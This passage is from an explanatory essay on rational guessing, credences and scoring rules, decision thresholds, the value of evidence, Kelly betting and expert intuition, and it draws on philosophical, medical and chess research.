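| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 0.88 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.76 |
| Any of the four | 100% | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best guess is "any of the four" when *J* is below 1.67, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" from 1.67 to 2.80, "Yale or Harvard" from 2.80 to 10.25, and "Yale" above that.

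"Harvard" is never the best guess because it rules out exactly as many schools as "Yale" and is less likely to be true. Both guesses get the same multiplier whatever *J* is, so "Yale" always scores higher. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" scores lower than "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" for the same reason. In general, a good guess never leaves out an option while including a less likely one.

Which guess is better also depends on the question. If someone asks whether Latif will go to Yale, there are only two possible answers, and each rules out the other. "No" is then the better guess at any value of *J*, since its probability is 62%. But "not Yale" is a bad answer to "where will he go?", because it leaves three schools open and excludes the most likely one.

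### Coins, dice and golfers

In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper accepts the general idea but not the formula. If someone thinks "heads" and "heads or tails" are equally good guesses about a fair coin, their *J* must be 4 on Dorst and Mandelkern's rule. With that *J*, their best guess about the roll of a die names exactly four of the six numbers. Skipper finds this odd, because when all the outcomes are equally likely, a person who is neither bold nor cautious should presumably think that one number, four numbers and all six are equally good guesses.

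Skipper's other objection concerns a golf tournament in which Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning and Phil Mickelson has 1%. "Woods" looks like a much better guess than "Woods or Mickelson". But if we divide the remaining 1% among more and more players, Dorst and Mandelkern's rule eventually favours "Woods or Mickelson". With *J* at 5, this happens once there are 159 players, because Mickelson is then such a small share of the possible answers that including him makes the guess only slightly less informative. Skipper thinks the number of players with almost no chance shouldn't matter.

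Skipper proposes raising *J* to a different power, the logarithm of the ratio of possible answers to answers the guess leaves open. This solves both problems. With natural logarithms, all guesses about a fair die are equally good when *J* is at its neutral value, about 2.72. In the law-school case, "Yale" is then the best guess at any value of *J* above about 2.32.

But the new formula sometimes forbids guesses that seem acceptable. Suppose three horses, Ajax, Benji and Cody, have winning chances of 50%, 26% and 24%. On Skipper's formula, "Ajax or Benji" is never the best guess, whatever *J* is. Anyone cautious enough to add Benji should also add Cody, who is nearly as likely to win. Dorst and Mandelkern allow "Ajax or Benji" for values of *J* between 2.28 and 3.51.

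Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, allow a guess unless another guess is at least as probable and at least as specific, and better in one of these ways. They therefore avoid choosing a formula. Their rule permits all four guesses in the table and "Ajax or Benji", but rules out "Harvard". It doesn't pick a single best guess. Linnemann and Azhar think which guess is best depends on what the guesser wants from the answer, which may vary from case to case.

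Their version seems the safest of the three, since the others depend on fine judgements about which guesses sound natural, which people may not share. Skipper admits, for instance, that some readers will want to switch from "Woods" to "Woods or Mickelson" when those two stand out from a crowd of outsiders.

Theories of guessing may also explain a famous mistake. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. Of the people they asked, 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people were judging which answer was the better guess. If Linda is 80% likely to be a feminist given that she is a bank teller, the more specific answer is the better guess on their rule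 when *J* is above 2.44. Linnemann and Azhar suggest instead that people have only vague credences about Linda. If the two answers seem about equally probable, the more specific one looks better.

### Are beliefs just best guesses?

The philosopher Ben Holguín argues that to believe something is to have it as one's best guess. If he is right, a person may believe that Latif will go to Yale even if the probability is only 38%, which the earlier rule about truth and error forbids. The views differ because under that rule one compares believing a claim only with believing its opposite or suspending judgement, while Holguín also considers the question the person is trying to answer.

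Holguín's view fits some of the ways people talk. "I think he'll go to Yale" sounds fine as an answer to "Where will he go?" The view would also make the lottery paradox less troubling. If someone asks whether ticket 1 will win, the best guess is no, and the same goes for each of the other tickets. If they ask which ticket will win, a cautious person can answer only that it will be one of the thousand. The contradiction appears when we combine answers to different questions.

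Dorst and Mandelkern are sympathetic to Holguín but acknowledge that believing something improbable is controversial in a way that guessing it is not. The difference makes sense, because we can make a guess while admitting that it is probably wrong, but it sounds close to contradictory to say "I believe he'll go to Yale, but he probably won't". Holguín may be describing a weak kind of belief, while Clifford was surely worried about a stronger one.

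### Gambling with a credence

If people can be bold or cautious in what they believe, perhaps they can be in their credences too. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”* (2017), adapts an example from Kelly in which two people have the same evidence about an election. The one who cares more about believing truths has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, while the one who cares more about avoiding error has a credence of 0.6. Kelly suggests that both could be rational, much as two diners with different tastes can rationally order different snacks.

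The Brier score shows what is wrong with this. As we saw with the mechanic, people can expect the best score when they state the credence they really have. If the evidence makes a Democratic win 70% likely, anyone who moves up to 90% or down to 50% should expect a worse score. Philosophers call a score "strictly proper" if it always works this way. Many scores do, though they differ in how severely they penalize large errors, so two people who care about accuracy in different ways have no reason to adopt different credences.

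Other scores do encourage gambling. If the penalty is just the distance between the credence and the truth, a credence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a credence of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so someone using this score should jump from 70% confidence to certainty. The philosophers Graham Oddie and James Joyce argued against all such scores. If we learn that a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, everyone agrees that our credence in heads should be 0.7. A score that rewards us for moving to a different number, when we have learned nothing else, can't be a good measure of how good our credence is.

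Horowitz concludes that James's point doesn't apply to credences. If two people see the same evidence, update by Bayes' rule and end up with credences of 0.7 and 0.6, the difference must come from their priors, not from their attitudes to truth and error.

Horowitz discusses one kind of exception. Suppose an evil scientist is going to change your credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8, and lets you choose. Strictly proper scores can rank the two options differently. The Brier score rates them equally, but a score whose penalty is the negative logarithm of the credence given to the actual outcome slightly favours 0.6. Horowitz doubts that this helps James's followers much, because nobody restricts our options in this way in ordinary disagreements.

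Skipper points out another gap. Strictly proper scores give people a reason to keep the credence they have, but no reason to have started with it. Suppose Mr Hazard begins with a credence of 0.8 that the number of stars is odd. Calculated from that credence, his expected penalty is 0.16 if he keeps it and 0.25 if he moves to 0.5. To show that he should have started at 0.5, we need a further argument about which credence the evidence supports.

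### A risk-taker's prior

Pettigrew thinks attitudes to risk have a role in choosing our priors. Before we have any evidence, we have no probabilities with which to calculate an expected score, so we need some other way to choose. He uses a rule based on one by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which ranks the possible outcomes of each choice from best to worst and gives a fixed weight to each place in the ranking. Risk-takers give more weight to the better outcomes and cautious people to the worse ones.

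With a single claim and the Brier score, there are only two outcomes. Suppose a risk-taker gives a weight of 0.8 to the better one. A credence of 0.8 has a penalty of 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, for a weighted penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A credence of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 either way. The risk-taker should choose 0.8 or 0.2, which do equally well because the weights depend on which outcome is better, not on whether the claim is true. Anyone who gives the better outcome a weight of 0.5 or less should choose 0.5.

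Once people have a prior, Pettigrew wants them to update it by Bayes' rule, so their differences carry over into their later credences. If they receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become posteriors of 0.67, 0.89 and 0.97. Pettigrew considers all of these rational. We still can't choose just any credence about the used car, because we had records showing that 20 in 100 break down. As Pettigrew notes, even people who think that evidence often permits several credences usually agree that we should match known chances.

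Babic (2025), in a review also called *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, observes that on Pettigrew's theory every possible prior is rational for someone with the right attitude to risk. That includes priors strongly in favour of a wild conspiracy theory. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.999 in such a theory, and sees evidence that is eight times more probable if the theory is false than if it is true, will still have a credence of 0.992. Pettigrew answers that we can object to how such people act on their beliefs. Babic would have liked more about what is wrong with the beliefs themselves.

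This objection is serious. Differences between moderate priors tend to shrink as evidence comes in. After four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, people who began at 0.2 and at 0.8 will both be above 0.999. But no fixed amount of evidence is enough to bring all the priors Pettigrew allows close together, and on many subjects we never get much evidence.

Babic also asks what stops a risk-taker from swapping a prior of 0.8 for one of 0.2 the next day. Pettigrew replies that changing one's credences without new evidence breaks Bayes' rule, unless one has stopped treating the old credences as authoritative and is starting again, which is neither rational nor irrational. Babic finds it hard to tell an irrational change from a fresh start. More fundamentally, Babic doubts that people can choose their beliefs as they choose their actions, which they would have to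 do to follow a rule for choosing priors.

Horowitz had raised a related doubt about an earlier version of Pettigrew's view. She objected that our tastes affect our practical choices throughout our lives, whereas on his theory our attitude to risk affects our credences only at the start, and a different rule takes over afterwards. She also argues that a prior is just another credence. If so, we can't show that different credences are rational merely by assuming that different priors are. This is less of a problem for Pettigrew than for others, because he argues for the different priors. But anyone who thinks a prior should reflect how plausible a claim is, and not its holder's attitude to risk, will reject his starting point.

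Babic prefers to use risk to describe credences rather than to choose them. On Babic's measure, a credence is risky if its penalty for inaccuracy depends heavily on whether the proposition is true. Under the Brier score, a credence of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.01 if the proposition is true and 0.81 if it is false, so it is very risky. A credence of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 either way. We can therefore call someone's credences risky without claiming that their taste for risk justifies them.

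### Judging credences by the guesses they support

All these arguments measure the accuracy of credences with numerical penalties. Horowitz (2026), in her forthcoming book *Guesswork*, tries to do without such penalties. She proposes that credences are accurate to the extent that they support true guesses when a person has to choose between a true claim and a false one. The person's sole aim is to guess truly, so specific guesses earn no extra reward, unlike in Dorst and Mandelkern's theory. A person may guess something they think is almost certainly false. Someone who has to choose between "the moon is made of green cheese" and "the next seven cars I see will be green Toyotas" should choose the claim about the Toyotas, without believing it.

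Suppose it is raining, and Susan has a credence of 0.8 in rain while Matthew has 0.6. If they have to choose between "rain" and "no rain", both guess correctly. But if they have to choose between "rain" and "heads" for a coin with a 70% chance of landing heads, Susan will say "rain" and be right, while Matthew will say "heads" and be wrong if the coin lands tails. Susan can expect to do better over many questions like this. Horowitz uses this to explain why a higher credence in a truth is more accurate.

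Her account also gives people a reason not to gamble with their credences. Suppose Susan is about to take an exam made up of such questions and can change her credence in rain first. If she lowered it to 0.6, she would choose "heads" over "rain" in a case where she now thinks rain is more likely. If she raised it to 1, she would choose "rain" over a claim she now thinks is 90% likely. Judged by her current credences, any change could only make her guesses worse.

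But this argument works only if Susan has credences in enough other claims. Horowitz imagines Tim and Jim, who have no opinions about anything except whether it is raining. Tim's credence in rain is 0.8 and Jim's is 0.6. The only question they can answer is "rain or no rain?", and they give the same answer, so on her account neither is more accurate. Tim could raise his credence to 1 without changing his guess, whereas under the Brier score the change would be a gamble. Horowitz suggests that a rational person would have credences of every strength, if only about imaginary coins with every possible weighting. This is a lot to ask of a real person, though she points out that other theories of credence make similar assumptions.

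## When is acting on incomplete information more than a gamble?

People can often put off deciding what to believe, but a doctor seeing a child with worrying symptoms has to do something, even if she only sends the family home. She can order more checks without believing that the child is seriously ill, as long as the probability of serious illness is high enough given what is at stake.

Let *B* be how much better it is to act than not to act if the claim is true, and *H* how much worse it is to act if the claim is false. At a probability of *p*, acting has the higher expected value when

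*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

This rule has the same form as the rule for believing outright, but *B* and *H* now measure what happens to the child instead of the value of true and false beliefs.

When Belgian doctors had a gut feeling that a child was seriously ill, against their own assessment, the chance of a serious infection was 4.3%, or one real case for every 22 false alarms. Further checks are therefore worthwhile if catching one case outweighs 22 false alarms. So few of the children were seriously ill that the true number of false alarms per case could easily be anywhere from about 7 to 70. A careful second examination takes a few minutes and would probably be worthwhile even at 70, but a night in hospital might not be.

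This is why the mechanic, who has a credence of 0.67 that the used car will break down, should refuse it at $3,000 but can buy it at $2,000. At the higher price, a buyer gains $1,000 if the car runs and loses $1,500 if it breaks down, so buying is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown is below 40%. At the lower price, the chance only has to be below 80%.

Doctors call *H*/(*B* + *H*) the treatment threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a threshold of 5% means leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) shows how patients' values affect the threshold. Suppose a drug prevents 80% of repeat blood clots but causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. If a patient thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, she should take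 the drug when her risk of another clot is above 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%. If she thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the threshold is 5%. Two patients with a 4% risk can therefore agree on the facts and sensibly make different choices.

### What a test is worth

You can often find out more before you act. Suppose you gain 100 if you act and are right, lose 100 if you act and are wrong, and get 0 if you decline. You have a 70% chance of being right, so acting now is worth 70 − 30 = 40 on average.

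Now suppose someone offers you a test that gives the correct result 80% of the time, whether you are right or wrong. This is what would happen in 100 such choices:

| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| You are right (70) | 56 | 14 |
| You are wrong (30) | 6 | 24 |

If you act only after a favourable result, you win 56 times and lose 6 times, for an average of 50. You miss 14 wins but avoid 24 losses, so the test is worth 10 per choice. It makes sense to use the test only if its price and the cost of the delay total less than 10.

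The same test can be worth much more, or nothing, depending on how sure you already are.

| Chance of being right | Value without the test | Value with the test | Worth of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 70% | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 90% | 80 | 80 | 0 |

A test doesn't help you decide if no result would change what you do. If your initial chance of being right is 90%, an unfavourable result would still leave it at 69%, which is enough to act on. If you start at 10%, even a favourable result would raise your chance to only 31%, so you would still decline.

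If the test costs 5, it is worth using only when your chance of being right is between 25% and 75%. Below that range it is better to decline, and above it to act without testing. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived a similar pair of thresholds for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). So a doctor who treats without testing isn't necessarily being hasty, particularly if the test could harm the patient.

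### When to stop

Suppose you can repeat the test at a cost of 5 each time, and its errors are independent. Each favourable result multiplies your odds of being right by 4, and each unfavourable one divides them by 4. If you start at 70%, the best plan is to act once favourable results are one ahead, when your chance of being right is 90%, and to give up once unfavourable results are two ahead, when it is 13%. This plan is worth about 51 after the cost of the tests, compared with 45 if you test only once.

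The statistician Abraham Wald studied rules of this kind in the 1940s. In his sequential test, you set an upper and a lower limit for the evidence, collect observations one at a time, and stop when the running total reaches either limit. Vul, Goodman and colleagues note in *One and Done?* (2014) that this test reaches a desired level of confidence faster than any other rule.

Suppose you think two answers equally likely and repeat an 80%-accurate test to choose between them. If you stop once one answer is two results ahead, you will be right 94% of the time and need 2.9 tests on average. If you fix the number of tests in advance and go with the majority, you need five to do as well. Stopping early saves tests because the first two results often agree.

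Wald's rule doesn't determine how much confidence is enough, which depends on the stakes and on how harmful a delay would be. The limits should therefore be closer together when delay is very harmful. Douven's simulated doctors couldn't adjust in this way because their threshold was fixed at 90%.

### One and done

Thinking also takes time, so Vul and colleagues asked how long people should think about a decision such as whether to take the bridge or the tunnel to the airport. In their model, a person thinks by imagining possible situations, or "samples", one at a time. If the person's evidence makes the bridge 70% likely to be quicker, each imagined journey has a 70% chance of favouring the bridge. The person then chooses the route that most of the samples favour.

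Someone who imagines one journey will choose the bridge 70% of the time, and so will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Someone who could think forever would always choose the bridge and be right 70% of the time. Across decisions in which every strength of evidence is equally common, people will be right 50% of the time with no samples, 67% with one, 70% with three and 75% with unlimited thought. The first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement.

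Suppose each decision takes five seconds to carry out and each sample takes one second to imagine, and that a right answer wins $1 while a wrong one loses $1.

| Samples per decision | Decisions in ten minutes | Share right | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 50% | $0 |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | $33 |
| 3 | 75 | 70% | $30 |

Someone who takes one sample makes more mistakes per decision than someone who takes three, but earns more. Vul and colleagues found that, with these payoffs, one sample is best whenever carrying out a decision takes less than about ten times as long as imagining a sample. They got similar results for choices among up to 32 options.

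People may make decisions by considering only a few examples. When researchers asked how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, people's answers varied about as much as real baking times do, as we would expect if each person had thought of only one or two cakes. Across 25 earlier experiments in which people predicted uncertain outcomes, they behaved as if they considered more examples when more money was at stake, with a correlation of 0.61.

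The argument assumes that the samples come from a credence that fits the evidence, so it shows only that a person with good knowledge can consult it briefly. The novice could imagine a hundred breakdowns and still know nothing about the car. The argument also assumes that the person can use the time saved to make more decisions. Someone with one large decision to make and a free afternoon should think for longer.

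### Free evidence

It seems obvious that we should use a test that costs nothing and causes no delay. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if some result would lead to a better choice. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached the same result in an unpublished note, and the philosopher Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931 (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

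The proof starts from the fact that someone who looks first can choose the best action for each possible result. For each result, that action is at least as good as whatever they would have chosen without looking, so looking first must also be at least as good on average. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income. If it picks the best tax system for each state, the total can't be lower than if it imposes one system on the whole country.

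Good's theorem is about averages, so free evidence can still mislead us in a particular case, as when the test put us off a winning choice 14 times out of 100. The theorem also assumes that looking doesn't change the facts that matter, and that people update by Bayes' rule and choose the action with the highest expected value. Wheeler, in *Less is More for Bayesians, Too*, reports Bayesian "lore" that the supposed exceptions to the theorem all involve a hidden cost of learning.

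Free evidence can hurt someone who gives it too much weight. Suppose you have a 90% chance of being right in our example, so acting without the test is worth 80 on average. If you always obey the test, you will win 72 times out of 100 and lose twice, for an average of only 70.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. A clock has no markings and one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. At a glance, you can tell where it points only to within one place on either side. You can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the number is odd, or a similar ticket for even numbers. If you don't look, each has a 50% chance of winning, so you buy neither. Suppose you look and the hand is at 53. You can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you buy the "even" ticket and lose. Wherever the hand points, you would buy the losing ticket, so you should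 expect to lose 60 cents if you look.

You could avoid the loss if you knew which three numbers you had been unable to rule out, because the true one is always in the middle. Ahmed and Salow reply that you can't see well enough to know this. Critics can answer that people always know what their evidence is, or that a glance would make the middle number seem the most likely, in which case looking would help. The example is too contrived to matter much in practice, but it shows that the theorem relies on people being able to tell what they have learned.

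### Committing without looking

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks it can be rational to refuse further evidence, and that doing so is part of having faith. In Buchak (2012), *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, a man finds an envelope containing evidence about whether his wife has been unfaithful. If he has faith in her, he won't open it to decide whether to stay. On Buchak's definition, a person acts on faith when they take a risk on a claim and would rather commit now than see more evidence first. They don't need to be certain or to raise their credence above what the evidence supports.

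On the usual theory, the effects of delay can make it rational to act on incomplete information. In one of Buchak's examples, a driver can take ten badly injured patients to hospital in a van that may not start, or one patient in a car that will. If all ten would die in the time it takes to check the van, checking it amounts to choosing the car. If only the number of lives saved matters, he should try the van whenever it has more than a 10% chance of starting. Buchak agrees with William James that when an opportunity won't come again, postponing a decision is itself a decision.

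Buchak also defends some people who refuse free evidence. She thinks a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes, which the usual theory of expected value forbids. To value a choice, her theory starts with the value of its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. In the usual theory, the weight is the probability of getting at least that improvement. A cautious person might instead use the square of this probability, which is smaller.

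Suppose such a person has a 90% chance of being right in our example. If she acts at once, the worst outcome is −100, and she has a 90% chance of doing 200 better, so the choice is worth −100 + 0.81 × 200 = 62 to her. If she takes the free test first and gets an unfavourable result, her chance of being right falls to 69%. By her standards this is too risky, because she needs about 71%, so she will decline. Looking first therefore gives her a 98% chance of avoiding a loss and a 72% chance of winning:

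−100 + 0.98² × 100 + 0.72² × 100 = 48

She prefers not to look at the test result because, in 100 cases, it would help her avoid 8 losses but also deter her from acting in 18 cases where she would have won. Someone who followed the usual theory would act whatever the result, and so would not care whether they looked.

She should still look first when the evidence would be strong. If the test were 99% accurate, looking first would be worth 79 to her. Buchak's argument applies only when the person is already confident and any bad news would be inconclusive. In *Lara Buchak replies* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), she repeated that faith is irrational without a high enough credence. So if the envelope contains clear photographs, her argument about risk gives the husband little reason to leave it sealed.

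The argument's success depends on whether this kind of caution is rational. The best-known support for it is a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would take $1,000 for certain over a lottery in which 89 tickets out of 100 pay $1,000, ten pay $2,000 and one pays nothing. But if those 89 tickets pay nothing under either option, many of them prefer a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. The usual theory rules out holding both preferences, because in each pair the 89 tickets pay the same whichever option we choose, but Buchak's theory allows it.

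The economist Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that any theory which allows such preferences will sometimes recommend avoiding free evidence, which could be a reason to reject these theories. Buchak suggested a compromise in which avoiding evidence may serve a person's goals but is still a mistake if the aim is to find out the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that this compromise fails. If people may be cautious about money in Buchak's way, they may presumably be cautious about accuracy too, and then avoiding evidence can sometimes be right even for someone who cares only about the truth. They leave open whether to accept this conclusion or give up Buchak's theory.

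Pettigrew and the philosopher R. A. Briggs have also argued that only people who follow the usual theory are rational. Pettigrew adds that the theory can represent the cautious preferences after all, and Briggs adds that cautious people lose a useful way of simplifying their decisions. Buchak rejects both arguments in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

Another, simpler response is that the cautious person avoids the test only because she expects to back out after a bad result. If she could resolve in advance to act anyway, seeing the result would neither help nor harm her, so she would have no reason to avoid the test.

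### Good odds and certain ruin

Some bets are reckless because their expected value is negative, like a $10 lottery ticket that pays out $5 on average. A bet with a positive expected value can also be reckless if it risks ruin, or if the person has no good reason to trust the odds.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and you can bet on it at even money as often as you like, starting with $25. If you stake everything on heads each time, you gain 20% on average per toss, more than with any other stake. But the first tail leaves you with nothing. After ten tosses, you have a 0.6% chance of having $25,600 and a 99.4% chance of having $0, which gives an average balance of $155.

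In the 1950s John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake if you want your money to grow as fast as possible in the long run. If you stake a fraction *f* of your money, a win multiplies it by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. With a probability *p* of winning, the long-run growth rate per bet is

*p* × ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1, which is 20% for this coin. The table shows what happens to $25 after 100 tosses.

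| Stake each time | Average balance | Balance after 60 heads and 40 tails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $181 | $113 |
| 20% | $1,263 | $187 |
| 40% | $55,000 | $20 |
| 100% | $2 billion | $0 |

The average keeps rising with the stake because of a few enormous wins that almost nobody gets. The last column shows the result of the most typical run of tosses, in which someone who stakes 40% each time loses money even though every bet was in their favour.

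In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They told the players that the coin would land heads 60% of the time and promised to pay out their final balance up to a limit, which turned out to be $250. A player who staked between 10% and 20% of their balance on each toss would have had about a 95% chance of reaching the limit. Only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen people staked everything on a single toss, and 41 bet on tails at least once.

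Kelly's rule suits someone who values each doubling of their money equally, but Haghani and Dewey say that most people are more cautious than that. On the other hand, $25 was presumably not all that the players owned, so they could reasonably take more risk with it than with their life savings. How much to risk depends on whether a loss would stop you from taking good bets later. A player who lost the $25 on the first toss could easily replace the money, but not the chance to keep playing a game worth almost $240.

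The rule also depends on knowing the odds. If the coin really lands heads 55% of the time, someone who keeps staking 20% will see almost no growth in the long run. If the coin is fair, they will typically lose about 2% of their money per toss. Since estimates of probability and value are often wrong, staking less than the rule gives is usually safer.

### Betting on an unknown urn

People can avoid this problem by refusing to bet when they don't know the odds. Most of the people Ellsberg asked leaned this way, preferring the urn with half red and half black balls to the one with an unknown mixture.

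One argument against preferring the urn with known odds uses a fair coin. Suppose you bet on red from the unknown urn if the coin lands heads, and on black if it lands tails. If a fraction *r* of the balls are red, your chance of winning is ½ × *r* + ½ × (1 − *r*), which is ½ whatever the mixture. The coin gives you known odds on the unknown urn, so you seem to have no reason to pay more to bet on the known one. But once the coin has landed heads, you are left with a bet on red from an urn you know nothing about, which is what you wanted to avoid.

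Some philosophers defend avoiding unknown odds by representing a person's belief as a range of credences instead of a single number. For example, a person's credence that a ball from the unknown urn is red might range from 0.3 to 0.7. If she is cautious and judges each bet by her lowest credence that it will win, she values a bet that pays $100 on red from that urn at $30, and the same bet on black at $30 too. She values a bet on either colour from the known urn at $50. This explains Ellsberg's result without assuming that anyone is confused.

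But this caution can also make free evidence unwelcome. Suppose she has the $100 bet that depends on the coin, and someone offers to buy it for $40. Before she sees the coin, she values the bet at $50 and refuses. If she sees heads, the bet becomes one on red, which she values at $30, so she sells. She also sells if she sees tails. By her present standards, she therefore expects to lose $10 by looking, although the coin gives her no information about the urn. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem fails for people with imprecise credences on the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. It describes this as a conflict between two compelling ideas, that rational people may have imprecise credences and that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence.

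Avoiding unknown odds is easiest to defend when someone else may know them. Suppose you win a bet by drawing a ball of a particular colour from an urn. If the person offering the bet filled the urn and chose the colour, you have good reason to expect few balls of that colour. You can then refuse because the offer is evidence that you will probably lose, not just because the odds are unknown.

Unknown odds can even be an advantage if you can bet more than once. Suppose every mixture in the unknown urn is equally likely, and you put each ball back after drawing it. Your first bet has a 50% chance of winning. If you then bet on the colour you just drew, your second bet has a 67% chance, because the first ball is evidence about the mixture. In the known urn, your chance stays at 50% because you already know the mixture. A manufacturer who can't calculate a new factory's odds of success may therefore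 do well to try a small one first, even if it is likely to lose a little money.

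## When does an expert's intuition deserve trust?

Fire commanders often have to give orders within a minute, going by what they can see. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders compare their options in so little time. They expected commanders to consider only two options, but most considered just one.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), explain how this can work. The commander recognizes a pattern learned over more than ten years of real and imagined fires, and a plausible action comes to mind with it. The commander imagines carrying out the action and, if it seems to work, gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or, if that fails, considers the next most plausible action. Klein uses the term recognition-primed decision making for this process, in which a deliberate check follows an intuitive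 leap.

Klein's interviews are better evidence of how commanders decide than of how often they are right. Nobody can replay a fire with different orders, so researchers in his field mostly identify experts by asking their colleagues. A commander counts as an expert if colleagues say that a fire would have spread less with that commander in charge. Chess players have ratings based on wins and losses, so we can be much surer which of them are experts.

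### What chess masters recognise

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. The masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, while weaker players considered more and often missed the best one.

William Chase and Herbert Simon suggested in 1973 that chess masters recognise familiar arrangements of pieces. They showed three players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good amateur 8 and a beginner 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master lost this advantage. The study had only three players, but later studies confirmed the main result. Some of them found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards.

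Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about ten years, or 10,000 hours, to learn them. The hours vary a good deal, and Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, mention players who became grandmasters after only 3,000.

Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On his account, a nurse senses that a baby is ill much as she notices that a friend looks tired. A cue she sees brings back information from memory, even if she doesn't know what the cue was.

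Researchers can sometimes find out which cues an expert's intuition relies on. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first they couldn't say how. When interviewers took them through particular cases in detail, the nurses described a range of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to train new staff. Much of what the experts knew turned out to be teachable, as with chick sexing.

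### Does it help an expert to stop and think?

If chess skill were only recognition, masters should play almost as well in a hurry. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) tested this with 20 grandmasters who had played one another at normal speed (about three minutes per move) and in "blitz" games (about seven and a half seconds per move). A chess program measured, in pawns, how much worse each move was than the best one available.

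| | Normal games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of an error, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Eighteen of the 20 did worse in blitz. Vidulich and Tsang conclude that intuition can't be the main basis of expertise. They also cite an experiment in which strong players said which move they thought of first and then had up to five minutes to choose. The players kept their first idea 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in hard ones, and their final moves were better.

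Grandmasters play worse in a hurry, so deliberation matters even to the best players, but this doesn't tell us what makes them better than other people. A study of blitz tournaments found that players' results in fast games closely matched their ratings from slow ones and accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in rank. Most of a strong player's advantage therefore seems to remain when there is hardly any time to think. Both findings fit Klein's model, in which experts come up with an action through recognition and catch its flaws through deliberation.

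Good players also seem to know when they can skip the check. Vidulich and Tsang examined games from 11 world championship matches, in which players had to make their first 40 moves within two and a half hours. From move 21 on, moves that took less than a minute were generally better than slower ones, presumably because the players moved quickly when the position was easy. The exception was the last five moves before the deadline, when they had to hurry even in hard positions and their errors rose sharply. Some of the fast moves may not have been intuitive, since players can think during their opponent's turn.

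The first idea may be especially good only at a high level of skill. Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated an earlier chess study with slightly lower-rated players. Unlike the stronger players, these players showed no clear tendency to think of better moves first. But their intuitive choices were no worse than the ones they made after deliberating.

*When should I trust my gut?* (Dane, Rockmann and Pratt, 2012) reports two laboratory experiments outside chess, one on basketball and one on telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. Both compared intuitive with analytic judgement among people who knew a lot or a little about the subject. Intuition compared more favourably with analysis among those who knew a lot than among those who knew little. This doesn't by itself mean that experts should prefer intuition. If novices got 50% right by intuition and 60% by analysis, and experts got 68% and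 70%, the gap would be smaller for experts, but analysis would still be more accurate.

Dane and colleagues chose tasks that are hard to break into parts. Boston College, where Pratt worked, said the lesson applies to broad evaluations that don't involve a set of smaller decisions. For example, someone may see at once that a bag looks wrong but has to work through a tax return line by line.

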